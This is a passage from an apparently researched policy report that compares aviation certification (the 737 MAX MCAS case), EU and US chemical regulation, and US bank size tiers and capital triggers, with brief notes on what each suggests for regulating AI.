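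Some employees did notice the danger. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Two days later, a review meeting concluded that false sensor readings did not require a redesign.

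The certification rules made the gap harder to see. For an update to an existing aircraft, the manufacturer has to examine what it changed and what those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the examination, even though MCAS now relied on their readings. The 510(k) route, which let through DePuy's hip implant, has a similar weakness.

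### Who did the checking

Like most aviation authorities, the FAA delegates some certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to act on the regulator's behalf. For the MAX, it initially let Boeing approve about 40 percent of the certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for about 87 percent (79 of 91). The FAA at first kept approval of the safety documents that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and another in January 2017, two months before it certified the plane.

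Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work, and found that company procedures discouraged them from taking concerns to the agency.

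Boeing and congressional investigators disagree about how much of this was deliberate. In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". The committee's best evidence is a 2013 email about a meeting of Boeing employees. In the email, an employee warned that presenting MCAS as new could mean "greater certification and training impact". The employees at the meeting agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, including its expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in test flights.

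Both accounts can be partly true, because the information reached the FAA in many documents that were spread across separate groups of officials. On the same morning in March 2016 that Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the more powerful version, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no violation of the rules.

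### What changed after the crashes

When the FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's repairs to the MAX, it listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands as the second. The redesigned system uses both sensors.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf.

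The act required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, and the FAA implemented this requirement in *Safety Management Systems* (2024). Safety+Health's *FAA rule means more aviation entities required to have a safety management system* contrasts this approach with the industry's traditional reliance on analysing past accidents.

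A separate rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), updated criteria from 1970. Under the old rules, the FAA could certify a plane with a hidden failure that would cause a catastrophe if a second failure occurred. Manufacturers now have to limit the likelihood of such combinations. The rule also applies more consistent criteria across an aircraft's systems, so the requirements for two systems are less likely to leave a hazard uncovered. European regulators had adopted some of these changes in 2003, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the FAA's delay let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance".

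The new criteria might not have caught the problem with MCAS, because a failure's class still depends on what the manufacturer expects pilots to do. The guidance issued with the rule may help more, because it addresses a recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions when they use new technology.

### What carries over to AI

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called for governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aviation, but the probability targets would be very hard to copy. Aviation regulators could start from a known accident rate, while AI developers have no such record for a catastrophe such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon. Each new model may also be able to do harm that earlier ones could not. Nor can developers assume that backups are independent. If one model checks another and both learned from similar data,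 they may make the same mistake, so multiplying their error rates would make the pair look safer than it is. And unlike a failing sensor, a person who wants to misuse a model will search for its weak points.

Software levels seem more promising, because they don't require a failure rate. But DO-178C relies on developers tracing code to written requirements and testing each decision in the code. A large AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and developers cannot match each number to a requirement. An AI regulator could still borrow the idea of demanding more evidence where the worst possible failure is more serious. The same model would then face light checks when it summarises documents and much stricter ones when it controls a power station.

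The lessons of MCAS apply more easily to AI. A model can become more dangerous without any retraining if its developer connects it to a payment system or lets it work unsupervised for days. A rule could require the model to be reclassified with every such expansion, and require developers to hand over unfavourable test results without being asked. A developer that relies on human reviewers to stop a model's harmful actions should also have to measure how often and how quickly they do so, using reviewers who don't know they are being tested.

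## Chemicals: testing before sale in Europe and proof of harm in the United States

Boeing had to give the FAA evidence about the 737 MAX before the plane could carry passengers, though some of that evidence turned out to be flawed. Governments have disagreed about whether to require something similar of chemical companies. In the European Union, a company must supply safety data before it sells a chemical. In the United States, chemicals already on the market in 1976 could stay there untested, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to gather evidence against each one it wanted to restrict.

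### No data, no market

The EU's system comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Article 5, headed "No data, no market" in REACH Online's *Title II*, forbids companies to make or sell a chemical in the EU before registering it, apart from some exemptions. The duty starts when a company makes or imports one tonne a year. The company sends its data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the data required increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. CHEMEXCIL's *Guide on the application of REACH Regulation*, a handbook from an Indian export council, sets out the requirements band by band. The main ones are:

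| Tonnes a year, per company | What the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical data such as melting point, boiling point and vapour pressure; tests for skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, poisoning by a single dose, and harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a first screening for harm to reproduction, mutation tests in mammalian cells, a short-term test on fish |
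| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study, a study of harm to unborn animals, long-term tests on fish and water fleas, data on build-up in living things |
| 1,000 or more | A study of unborn animals in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction, long-term tests on soil and sediment life, and in some cases a cancer study |

Each band includes the requirements of the bands below it. From 10 tonnes, the company must also write a chemical safety report, according to Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. In the two lower bands, the company runs any missing tests itself. The tests in the two upper bands take longer and use more animals, so the company must propose them to ECHA first. REACH Online's *Annex VI* allows new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort.

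Registration is much weaker than the approval a heart valve needs. Before sales begin, ECHA checks that the file is complete, but it does not judge the quality of the data or decide whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. REACH goes further than most preemptive rules in covering existing products, because companies also had to register chemicals they were already selling, with deadlines from 2010 to 2018. The first deadline covered the largest volumes and chemicals known to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm.

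### Old chemicals in the United States

Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA had to review new chemicals before companies could sell them, but existing chemicals could stay on the market without any safety testing. Rothschild (2023) writes in *Unreasonable Risk* that there were tens of thousands of existing chemicals and that they make up the vast majority of those in use today. In the same year, Congress also let older medical devices stay on sale, but it at least told the FDA to review the most dangerous types.

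To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which the law did not define. EPA also had to consider the economic consequences and choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. Because EPA could not act without evidence, a company with an untested chemical had little reason to investigate it.

EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre that manufacturers used in insulation, cement and brake linings. By the 1960s, scientists widely agreed that it caused cancer. Rothschild cites a low estimate of 300,000 American deaths from asbestos over the twentieth century. If EPA could restrict any existing chemical, it should have been able to restrict asbestos.

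### The asbestos ban that failed

EPA announced its plans in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989, EPA issued a rule to ban most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life, depending on which figures are combined. EPA left out many other health benefits because it had not quantified them.

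Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) held that EPA lacked "substantial evidence", the standard of proof Congress had chosen for these rules. For some products, most of EPA's case relied on exposure estimates borrowed from similar products, a method EPA disclosed only after the hearings. The judges also objected that EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing. To show that a ban was the least burdensome option, EPA had to estimate how many lives milder measures would save and what they would cost. The judges refused to let EPA use unquantified benefits to justify a ban regardless of its cost.

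The court did allow EPA to ban asbestos products that companies had stopped making (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). EPA therefore kept its power to act before harm mainly for products that were no longer being sold.

Rothschild reports that EPA never reissued the ban and did not try to ban another existing chemical under the original law. Many officials and environmental groups concluded that the law made bans impossible because no agency could meet the requirement to weigh costs against benefits. But Rothschild, drawing on archival documents, argues that EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. The documents show that EPA refused to fully quantify the harm and fought with the White House budget office over whether the workplace safety regulator should handle asbestos instead.

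This disagreement matters for anyone designing a similar law. Congress needed to relax the legal test if it was impossible to meet, but if EPA had made its case badly, a new test might not help much, because a regulator that has to prove harm needs good data under almost any standard.

### The 2016 reform and the second ban

By the 2010s, states had more than 1,100 laws of their own on chemical harms, and the chemical industry wanted uniform federal rules. Congress struck a deal in 2016. EPA may no longer consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, though it can still consider cost when it chooses restrictions. It also no longer has to prove that the restrictions it chooses are the least burdensome option. In return, the industry got a broader override of state law. Rothschild thinks the Democrats who negotiated the deal gave up too much for a change that did not address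 the real problem.

In March 2024, EPA used the reformed law to ban chrysotile, the type of asbestos still in use. The ban covers gaskets, some vehicle brakes, brake blocks on oil rigs, and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine, with phase-out periods ranging from months to years. EPA began to reconsider the rule in 2025, under a new administration, but dropped the effort that July (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*).

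Industry groups argued in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, ruled that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. The industry associations, for example, had not shown which companies belonged to them. The ruling leaves the ban in place, 47 years after EPA first announced its plans for asbestos, but the court did not decide whether EPA had justified the ban.

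A ruling two months earlier suggests that EPA might have lost on that question. On September 15, another panel of the same court struck down EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, citing legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole. The court required it to judge each use separately and found no adequate support for its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

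The defeat partly supports Rothschild's view, since a weak evidentiary record hurt EPA again even after Congress had changed the test. The defeat doesn't mean that methylene chloride is safe. In 2020, EPA evaluated 53 uses separately and found an unreasonable health risk in 47, so it may be able to justify many of the same restrictions again, though it would have to do more work for each one.

The date a chemical or use entered the market also still matters. Inhance treats plastics with fluorine, which produced long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, and EPA used its powers over new uses to order the company to stop. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?*, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the orders because the process was not new. A company that had run a risky process for years was therefore better protected against these powers than one about to start.

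### How REACH has worked

REACH gives regulators information that EPA often lacked, but only if the files are accurate. The original regulation required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the files in each band for compliance, and the European Commission later raised that minimum to 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, a company can sell a chemical for years using data that no official has examined closely.

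Companies pay for the tests and the paperwork. REACH reduces the cost by requiring companies that register the same chemical to share data, which also avoids repeating tests on animals. Each company must still file its own registration, with its own volumes and uses.

The EU restricts chemicals slowly. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counted 11 restrictions adopted since 2022, or between two and three a year, and 6 more in the final stages. The count understates the effect, because one restriction can cover a whole family of chemicals. But the pace is also slow partly because regulators have to show that a chemical's risk is unacceptable before they can restrict it, a part of REACH that resembles the American system. The data that companies have to supply makes this easier to show but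 doesn't guarantee that regulators will succeed.

The Commission announced a major revision of REACH in 2020 and postponed it several times. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said there would be no proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She explained that companies needed legal certainty. A Council of the European Union document adds that the industry faced high energy costs and foreign competitors that did not follow EU rules. The Commission can still make smaller changes through a committee procedure, and these will focus on reducing complexity, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society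 groups opposed it.

The United States may be moving towards narrower reviews too. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes an EPA proposal to leave out uses and exposures that the agency considers unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. This would save work, but EPA would have to judge which uses are safe before studying them fully.

### Tonnage as a proxy for risk

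REACH sets its bands by volume because volume gives some indication of how much of a chemical could reach people and the environment, but volume doesn't indicate how poisonous the chemical is. Suppose one company sells 1,000 tonnes a year of a solvent that harms people at 100 milligrams a day, and another sells 2 tonnes a year of a compound that harms them at 0.1 milligrams a day. The solvent amounts to 10 billion harmful daily doses and the compound to 20 billion. If the same share of each escapes, the compound is more dangerous, but it falls in the lowest band and the solvent in the highest.

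Volume is also an imperfect measure of exposure. A chemical that stays inside sealed factory equipment may reach almost nobody, while a few tonnes in a cosmetic can reach the skin of millions. The thresholds also apply to each company separately, so if 50 importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a chemical, 45 tonnes enter the EU without any importer having to register.

The first reason to use volume anyway is cost. If a company recovered the cost of €1 million in tests from one year's sales, it would add €1,000 to the price of each tonne at 1,000 tonnes and €500,000 at 2 tonnes. Many small-volume products would disappear, including harmless ones. Brock and Evans made a similar argument about small firms, which have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed compliance cost.

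Volume is also easy to check, because companies keep production, import and sales records, though they have a reason to under-report. ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022) covers companies that move to a lower band after learning that ECHA is about to demand more data. Since 2022, ECHA has been able to take such a change into account until it sends its final decision, but the company has to prove its volume. If the company really has cut production, exposure probably falls too, so the avoidance is less harmful than it looks. Splitting the same volume between two subsidiaries would not reduce exposure.

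Perhaps the best argument for using volume is that regulators can't sort chemicals by toxicity before anyone has tested them. Volume, like training compute, is known before testing. In the lowest volume band, REACH also uses a rough prediction of toxicity. According to REACH Online's *Annex VII*, some existing chemicals made in amounts of 1 to 10 tonnes need only physical data unless they meet warning criteria, which include signs, often from computer models, that a chemical may cause cancer or reproductive harm.

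REACH has separate rules for chemicals already known to be very dangerous, and these apply at any volume. ECHA keeps a list of "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or that persist and build up in living things. The Commission can place a listed chemical under authorisation, and companies then have to stop using it after a set date unless they get permission. Unlike in an ordinary restriction, the company has to make the case, by showing either that it can control the risk or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

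These rules weaken the objection to tonnage, but they work only once someone has recognised the danger. REACH requires no study of reproduction or long-term exposure in the lowest band, and it requires the full cancer study only at 1,000 tonnes, and then only in some cases. A potent chemical made in small amounts could escape the stricter rules because the lighter ones never required the test that would have revealed its danger. Regulators would have to learn of it from a computer prediction, research outside REACH, or people who had already fallen ill.

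## Banks: rules that tighten with size and triggers that force early action

Bank regulators in the United States also sort banks by size, measured by total assets, which are mostly loans and securities. Size is a better proxy for potential damage in banking than tonnage is for chemicals. More depositors, borrowers and other banks depend on a large bank, so its failure usually does more damage. But size is a poor guide to how likely a bank is to fail.

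Since 1991, US law has required regulators to step in when the owners' capital in a bank falls below fixed levels, and eventually to close the bank. Before Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, it faced neither the strictest size-based rules nor intervention under the capital rule. It was in the lowest of four tiers for large banks, and its capital ratios were well above the level required for the best of five capital categories.

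### From one threshold to four categories

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, to set tougher standards for banking companies with $50 billion or more in assets. The standards covered capital, liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice), stress tests, and plans for winding up a failed company. They applied to the whole company, as some proposed rules for AI developers would.

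In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for tougher standards to $250 billion but let the Fed apply them to banks with $100 billion or more. The Fed used that discretion in October 2019 to create four categories of banks. Category I holds the eight American banks that matter most to the global financial system, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Regulatory Tailoring Proposal for Large Firms* (2019). The Fed sorts the rest by assets and four other indicators: cross-border activity, assets outside banking, commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet, and short-term wholesale funding, which is money from large lenders who can withdraw it quickly.

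| Category | Which banks | Liquidity coverage ratio | Fed's stress test | Bank's own capital stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The eight globally important banks | Full | Every year | Every year |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Full | Every year | Every year |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in any of the other three indicators | Full, or 85 percent with less than $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding | Every year | Every two years |
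| IV | Other banks with $100 billion in assets | None, or 70 percent with at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding | Every two years | None |

The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. This ratio must be at least 100 percent, so a bank that would lose $50 billion has to hold at least $50 billion in such assets. Under the 70 percent version, $35 billion would be enough. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Regulatory Tailoring for Large Domestic and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2019) points out that the reduction can be smaller in practice, because a parent company may be able to count less of what its subsidiaries hold.

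In its stress test, the Fed estimates how far a bank's capital would fall in a hypothetical recession. Banks in all four categories must also test for themselves whether they could meet withdrawals, monthly in the top three categories and quarterly in Category IV.

### How SVB outgrew its rules

SVB served technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as investors poured money into start-ups, which deposited it at the bank. SVB put most of this money into long-term securities when interest rates were extremely low.

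Such securities lose value when rates rise. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent interest a year. If new bonds start to pay 4 percent, the old one is worth only about $80. The bank will still get its $100 back if it can wait ten years, but it can't wait if depositors want their money sooner.

SVB's managers had warnings of this danger. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. In April 2022, managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

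The Fed's rules tightened too slowly for a bank growing this fast. SVB entered Category IV in June 2021, when its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. Using an average delays the move for any fast-growing bank. A bank with assets of $70 billion, $85 billion, $105 billion and $125 billion in four successive quarters would average about $96 billion and still be below the threshold.

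SVB then had time to adapt to the Category IV rules. The liquidity rules did not apply to it until July 2022, and its first Fed stress test was due in 2024. It failed before that test, 21 months after entering the category. An SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag behind growth, and the transition periods effectively allowed for this lag.

Size also determined how closely the Fed watched SVB. In 2018, the Fed raised its threshold for intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, and it estimated that this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. About eight people supervised it until early 2021, when the Fed set up a new team that grew to 20.

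The smaller team had measured stable funding by counting "core" deposits, which left out large fixed-term deposits and those that came through brokers. This measure suited ordinary regional banks. SVB looked safe by it, although most of its deposits were in accounts above the insurance limit. In May 2021, supervisors gave SVB's liquidity their top rating.

### The run

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Federal insurance covers deposits only up to $250,000, and 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

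Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Together that was about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10. Washington Mutual had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

Regulators then protected all of SVB's depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. To do this, they had to find that the bank's failure put the wider financial system at risk, even though the Fed had placed SVB among the large banks whose failure would matter least.

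### What the older rules would have required

Before 2019, the strictest liquidity and capital rules applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB had $212 billion in assets when it failed, but its foreign exposure had passed $10 billion in 2020, so the strictest rules would have applied to it under the old thresholds. The Federal Reserve calculated how those rules would have affected the bank.

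SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, and it would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its ratio would have been 73 percent in September 2022 and 83 percent in February 2023, when the shortfall was about $14 billion. SVB would have passed the 70 percent version in all of those months.

The old rules would also have made SVB subtract from its capital the paper losses on securities it was willing to sell. That would have cut its capital by $1.9 billion and its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still far above the required 7 percent. SVB would also have taken the Fed's stress test every year from 2020.

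These rules probably would not have stopped the run once it began. An extra $14 billion would have covered about a third of the first day's withdrawals. Duffie, a finance scholar at Stanford, notes that more deposits left SVB in one day than the liquidity rule assumed would leave in a month. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* says the rule treats some of the assets and liabilities that caused SVB's problems relatively favourably. The Fed's stress tests in those years covered deep recessions with interest rates near zero, but SVB was hurt by rising rates. American Action Forum's *Biden Regulatory Rollback Would Not Prevent Another SVB* (2023) concludes that keeping the pre-2018 rules would have made no difference.

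That goes too far, because it overlooks what SVB might have done differently in 2022. Under the older rules, SVB would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter. Few banks could report a ratio of 73 percent, when the law requires 100, without having to act at once. SVB would have had to buy more liquid assets or raise money about six months before the run, while its depositors were still fairly calm. The bank's own stress tests, which the older rules also required, might have covered rising interest rates. So the older rules would have been more useful as an early warning than as a reserve of cash.

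### Did the tiers fail, or the supervisors?

The Fed's 2023 review blamed SVB's managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors, and also the weaker rules. Supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. SVB repeatedly failed its internal liquidity tests from July 2022. These failures breached the Fed's regulations and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors accepted them as an "operational" shortfall. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its weaknesses, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

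A later review puts much more of the blame on supervisors. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned it from the consulting firm Starling and presented its first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) reports that the review concluded staff knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought doing nothing was personally safer than acting and being wrong, and it was unclear who had authority to decide. Bowman said the change in the rules had not caused the delays. The review also found that 96 percent of social media activity about the run came after SVB was certain to fail, whereas the 2023 review had said social media fuelled the withdrawals.

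Critics question Bowman's impartiality. A letter from senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), pointed out that Bowman had voted for the looser rules and that earlier government reviews had called them a key contributor to the failures of 2023. The Fed did not release the full report when Bowman announced the findings. According to McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, an interim version relied on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed. The 2023 review also had a conflict of interest, because the Fed was judging itself under a vice chair, Michael Barr, who wanted stricter rules.

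The two accounts are partly compatible because each is strongest on a different period. By March 2022, SVB was in the higher tier, and its larger supervisory team had found serious problems. More rules would have achieved little if supervisors would not enforce the ones SVB was already breaking. But the higher thresholds had kept SVB under light supervision while it took on most of its risk. They also left the new team with good ratings from the old one, and staff found it awkward to downgrade a bank the Fed had just called satisfactory.

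The looser policy may have affected supervisors' behaviour too. In interviews for the 2023 review, Fed staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. Supervisors also avoided anything that looked like applying large-bank standards early. The policy change, which Bowman says did not cause the delays, could therefore explain some of the caution that Starling found.

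### Staying below a threshold

Banks near a threshold have a reason to stay below it, like the French firms in Kaplow's examples that avoided hiring a fiftieth worker. Suppose a bank earns 1 percent a year on its assets, and crossing $100 billion in assets adds $50 million a year in compliance costs. It would need another $5 billion in assets to break even. A bank with $99 billion would then do best to stop growing or to merge with another bank and end up far above the threshold.

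New York Community Bank kept its assets just below the $50 billion threshold for years. After Congress raised the threshold, the bank bought a rival, Flagstar, and in March 2023 it took over much of the failed Signature Bank, which carried it past $100 billion and into Category IV. In January 2024, it cut its dividend by about 70 percent, partly to build up the capital and liquidity it needed in the new category. It also reported unexpectedly large loan losses, and its share price fell by more than a third in a day. The bank had to deal with the bad loans and the tougher rules at the same time, although the threshold did not cause the bad loans.

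Avoidance also complicates the Fed's estimates for SVB. The Fed acknowledges that, under the old rules, the bank might have limited its size or foreign exposure to escape the strictest requirements. It could have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion and still used the same uninsured deposits to buy the same long-term securities. A bank that stays below a threshold by growing less would at least do less damage if it failed, but the public gains almost nothing when a bank trims an indicator that has little to do with its main risk.

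Fixed thresholds also become stricter as prices rise and the economy grows. Bowman (2026) argues in *Supervision and regulation* that small, low-risk banks end up under rules meant for much larger ones merely by keeping pace with the economy. If the economy and an $80 billion bank both grow by 5 percent a year in dollar terms, the bank will pass $100 billion within five years, although its share of the economy hasn't changed.

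Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has made higher thresholds a priority. In January 2026, she suggested tying them to the size of the economy in current dollars, Banking Dive reported. American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business are among the banks that would benefit most from an update (Walker, 2026, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*). In October, Bowman announced plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). On December 1, the Fed was still developing a proposal, which would adjust the thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

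Regular adjustment would be fairer to banks that grow with the economy, and it would spare Congress from revisiting the size thresholds. It would not help with a bank that triples in size in two years. To handle such banks, the Fed would need to shorten their transition periods or move them up a tier based on growth alone.

### Why Congress limited regulators' discretion

Congress had already tried to deal with slow supervisors after the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and hundreds became insolvent. Regulators relaxed the accounting rules and let many stay open in the hope that they would recover.

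This gave the owners a reason to gamble. Suppose an insolvent thrift has assets of $95 million and owes its insured depositors $100 million. If regulators close it now, the insurance fund loses $5 million. If they leave it open, the owners can make a bet with a 20 percent chance of gaining $30 million and an 80 percent chance of losing $20 million. On average the bet loses $10 million. But the owners keep $25 million if they win and lose nothing more if the bet fails, so it is worth an average of $5 million to them. The insurance fund's expected loss rises from $5 million to $20 million. Insured depositors have no reason to object, because they get their money back either way.

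The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Regulators had been slow to act, partly because closing a thrift meant admitting a loss, while waiting might pass the problem to someone else. Thrift owners also had political allies. Five senators met regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, whose company owned Lincoln Savings.

In 1991, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which created prompt corrective action. According to UNSW's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, its purpose is to make regulators deal promptly with capital shortages and so minimise losses to the insurance fund. Congress imposed the triggers on both banks and regulators. AI companies also promise certain responses in advance in their safety frameworks, but they wrote those promises themselves.

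### Five categories, from healthy to closed

The triggers depend on several measures of capital. Three of them compare capital with the bank's assets, weighted by risk so that a business loan counts for much more than a government bond. The strictest definition of capital, "common equity", is mainly shareholders' money, while "tier 1" and "total" capital include progressively more. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with unweighted assets. A bank must meet every minimum for its category.

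| Category | Total, tier 1 and common equity ratios | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10, 8 and 6.5 percent | At least 5 percent | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8, 6 and 4.5 percent | At least 4 percent | The bank needs a waiver to accept deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below any of the levels for "adequately capitalised" | Below 4 percent | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, limit its growth, and get approval for acquisitions and new branches |
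| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6, 4 or 3 percent | Below 3 percent | Regulators must also take stronger steps, such as forcing the bank to sell shares, merge or replace its managers, and executives need approval for bonuses and raises |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used; the test is tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or less | Not used | Regulators must generally take over the bank within 90 days |

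No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Regulators can delay taking over a critically undercapitalised bank only if they document why another course would better protect the insurance fund.

A bank with $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital has a leverage ratio of 6 percent. If it loses about $11 million, it is no longer well capitalised. It becomes undercapitalised at a loss of about $21 million, significantly undercapitalised at $31 million and critically undercapitalised at $41 million. Regulators then close it while it still has about $19 million in capital. In theory, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the insurance fund pays nothing.

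### Why capital was a late signal

The wave of bank failures after 2008 was the first large test of prompt corrective action. The Dodd-Frank Act ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to study the results. The GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process and then failed had caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that had failed without going through it.

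The cause is how banks measure capital. A loan reduces capital only once the bank records a loss on it, and managers can delay that in the hope that the borrower will recover. If the bank in the example had $100 million in bad loans but had recorded only $41 million, regulators would close it believing that it had $19 million left. In fact it would owe $40 million more than it owned, and the insurance fund would have to pay the difference.

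The GAO found that poor earnings, deteriorating loans, weak liquidity and heavy concentration in one type of lending helped to predict failure. Regulators had often noticed these problems well before capital fell, but they were inconsistent about whether and when they acted. The GAO suggested raising the capital thresholds, adding a measure of how much risk a bank was taking, or adding a trigger based on something like the quality of its loans.

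The GAO's comparison is not fully fair to prompt corrective action because it covers only banks that failed, leaving out the banks that raised capital or found a buyer because they feared the restrictions. Most of the regulators and experts the GAO consulted thought the system encouraged banks to hold more capital and made closures more orderly. The GAO's finding still shows that the triggers came too late to protect the insurance fund, which had a deficit of about $21 billion by the end of 2009.

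Capital was an even weaker warning sign at SVB. Its common equity ratio at the end of 2022 was 12.1 percent, almost twice the level for a well-capitalised bank, so it never triggered prompt corrective action. The ratio left out about $15 billion in pre-tax paper losses on securities that SVB intended to hold until they matured, which was more than its $13.7 billion in common equity. Even the pre-2019 rules would have left out these losses, because those rules counted only paper losses on securities that a bank was willing to sell.

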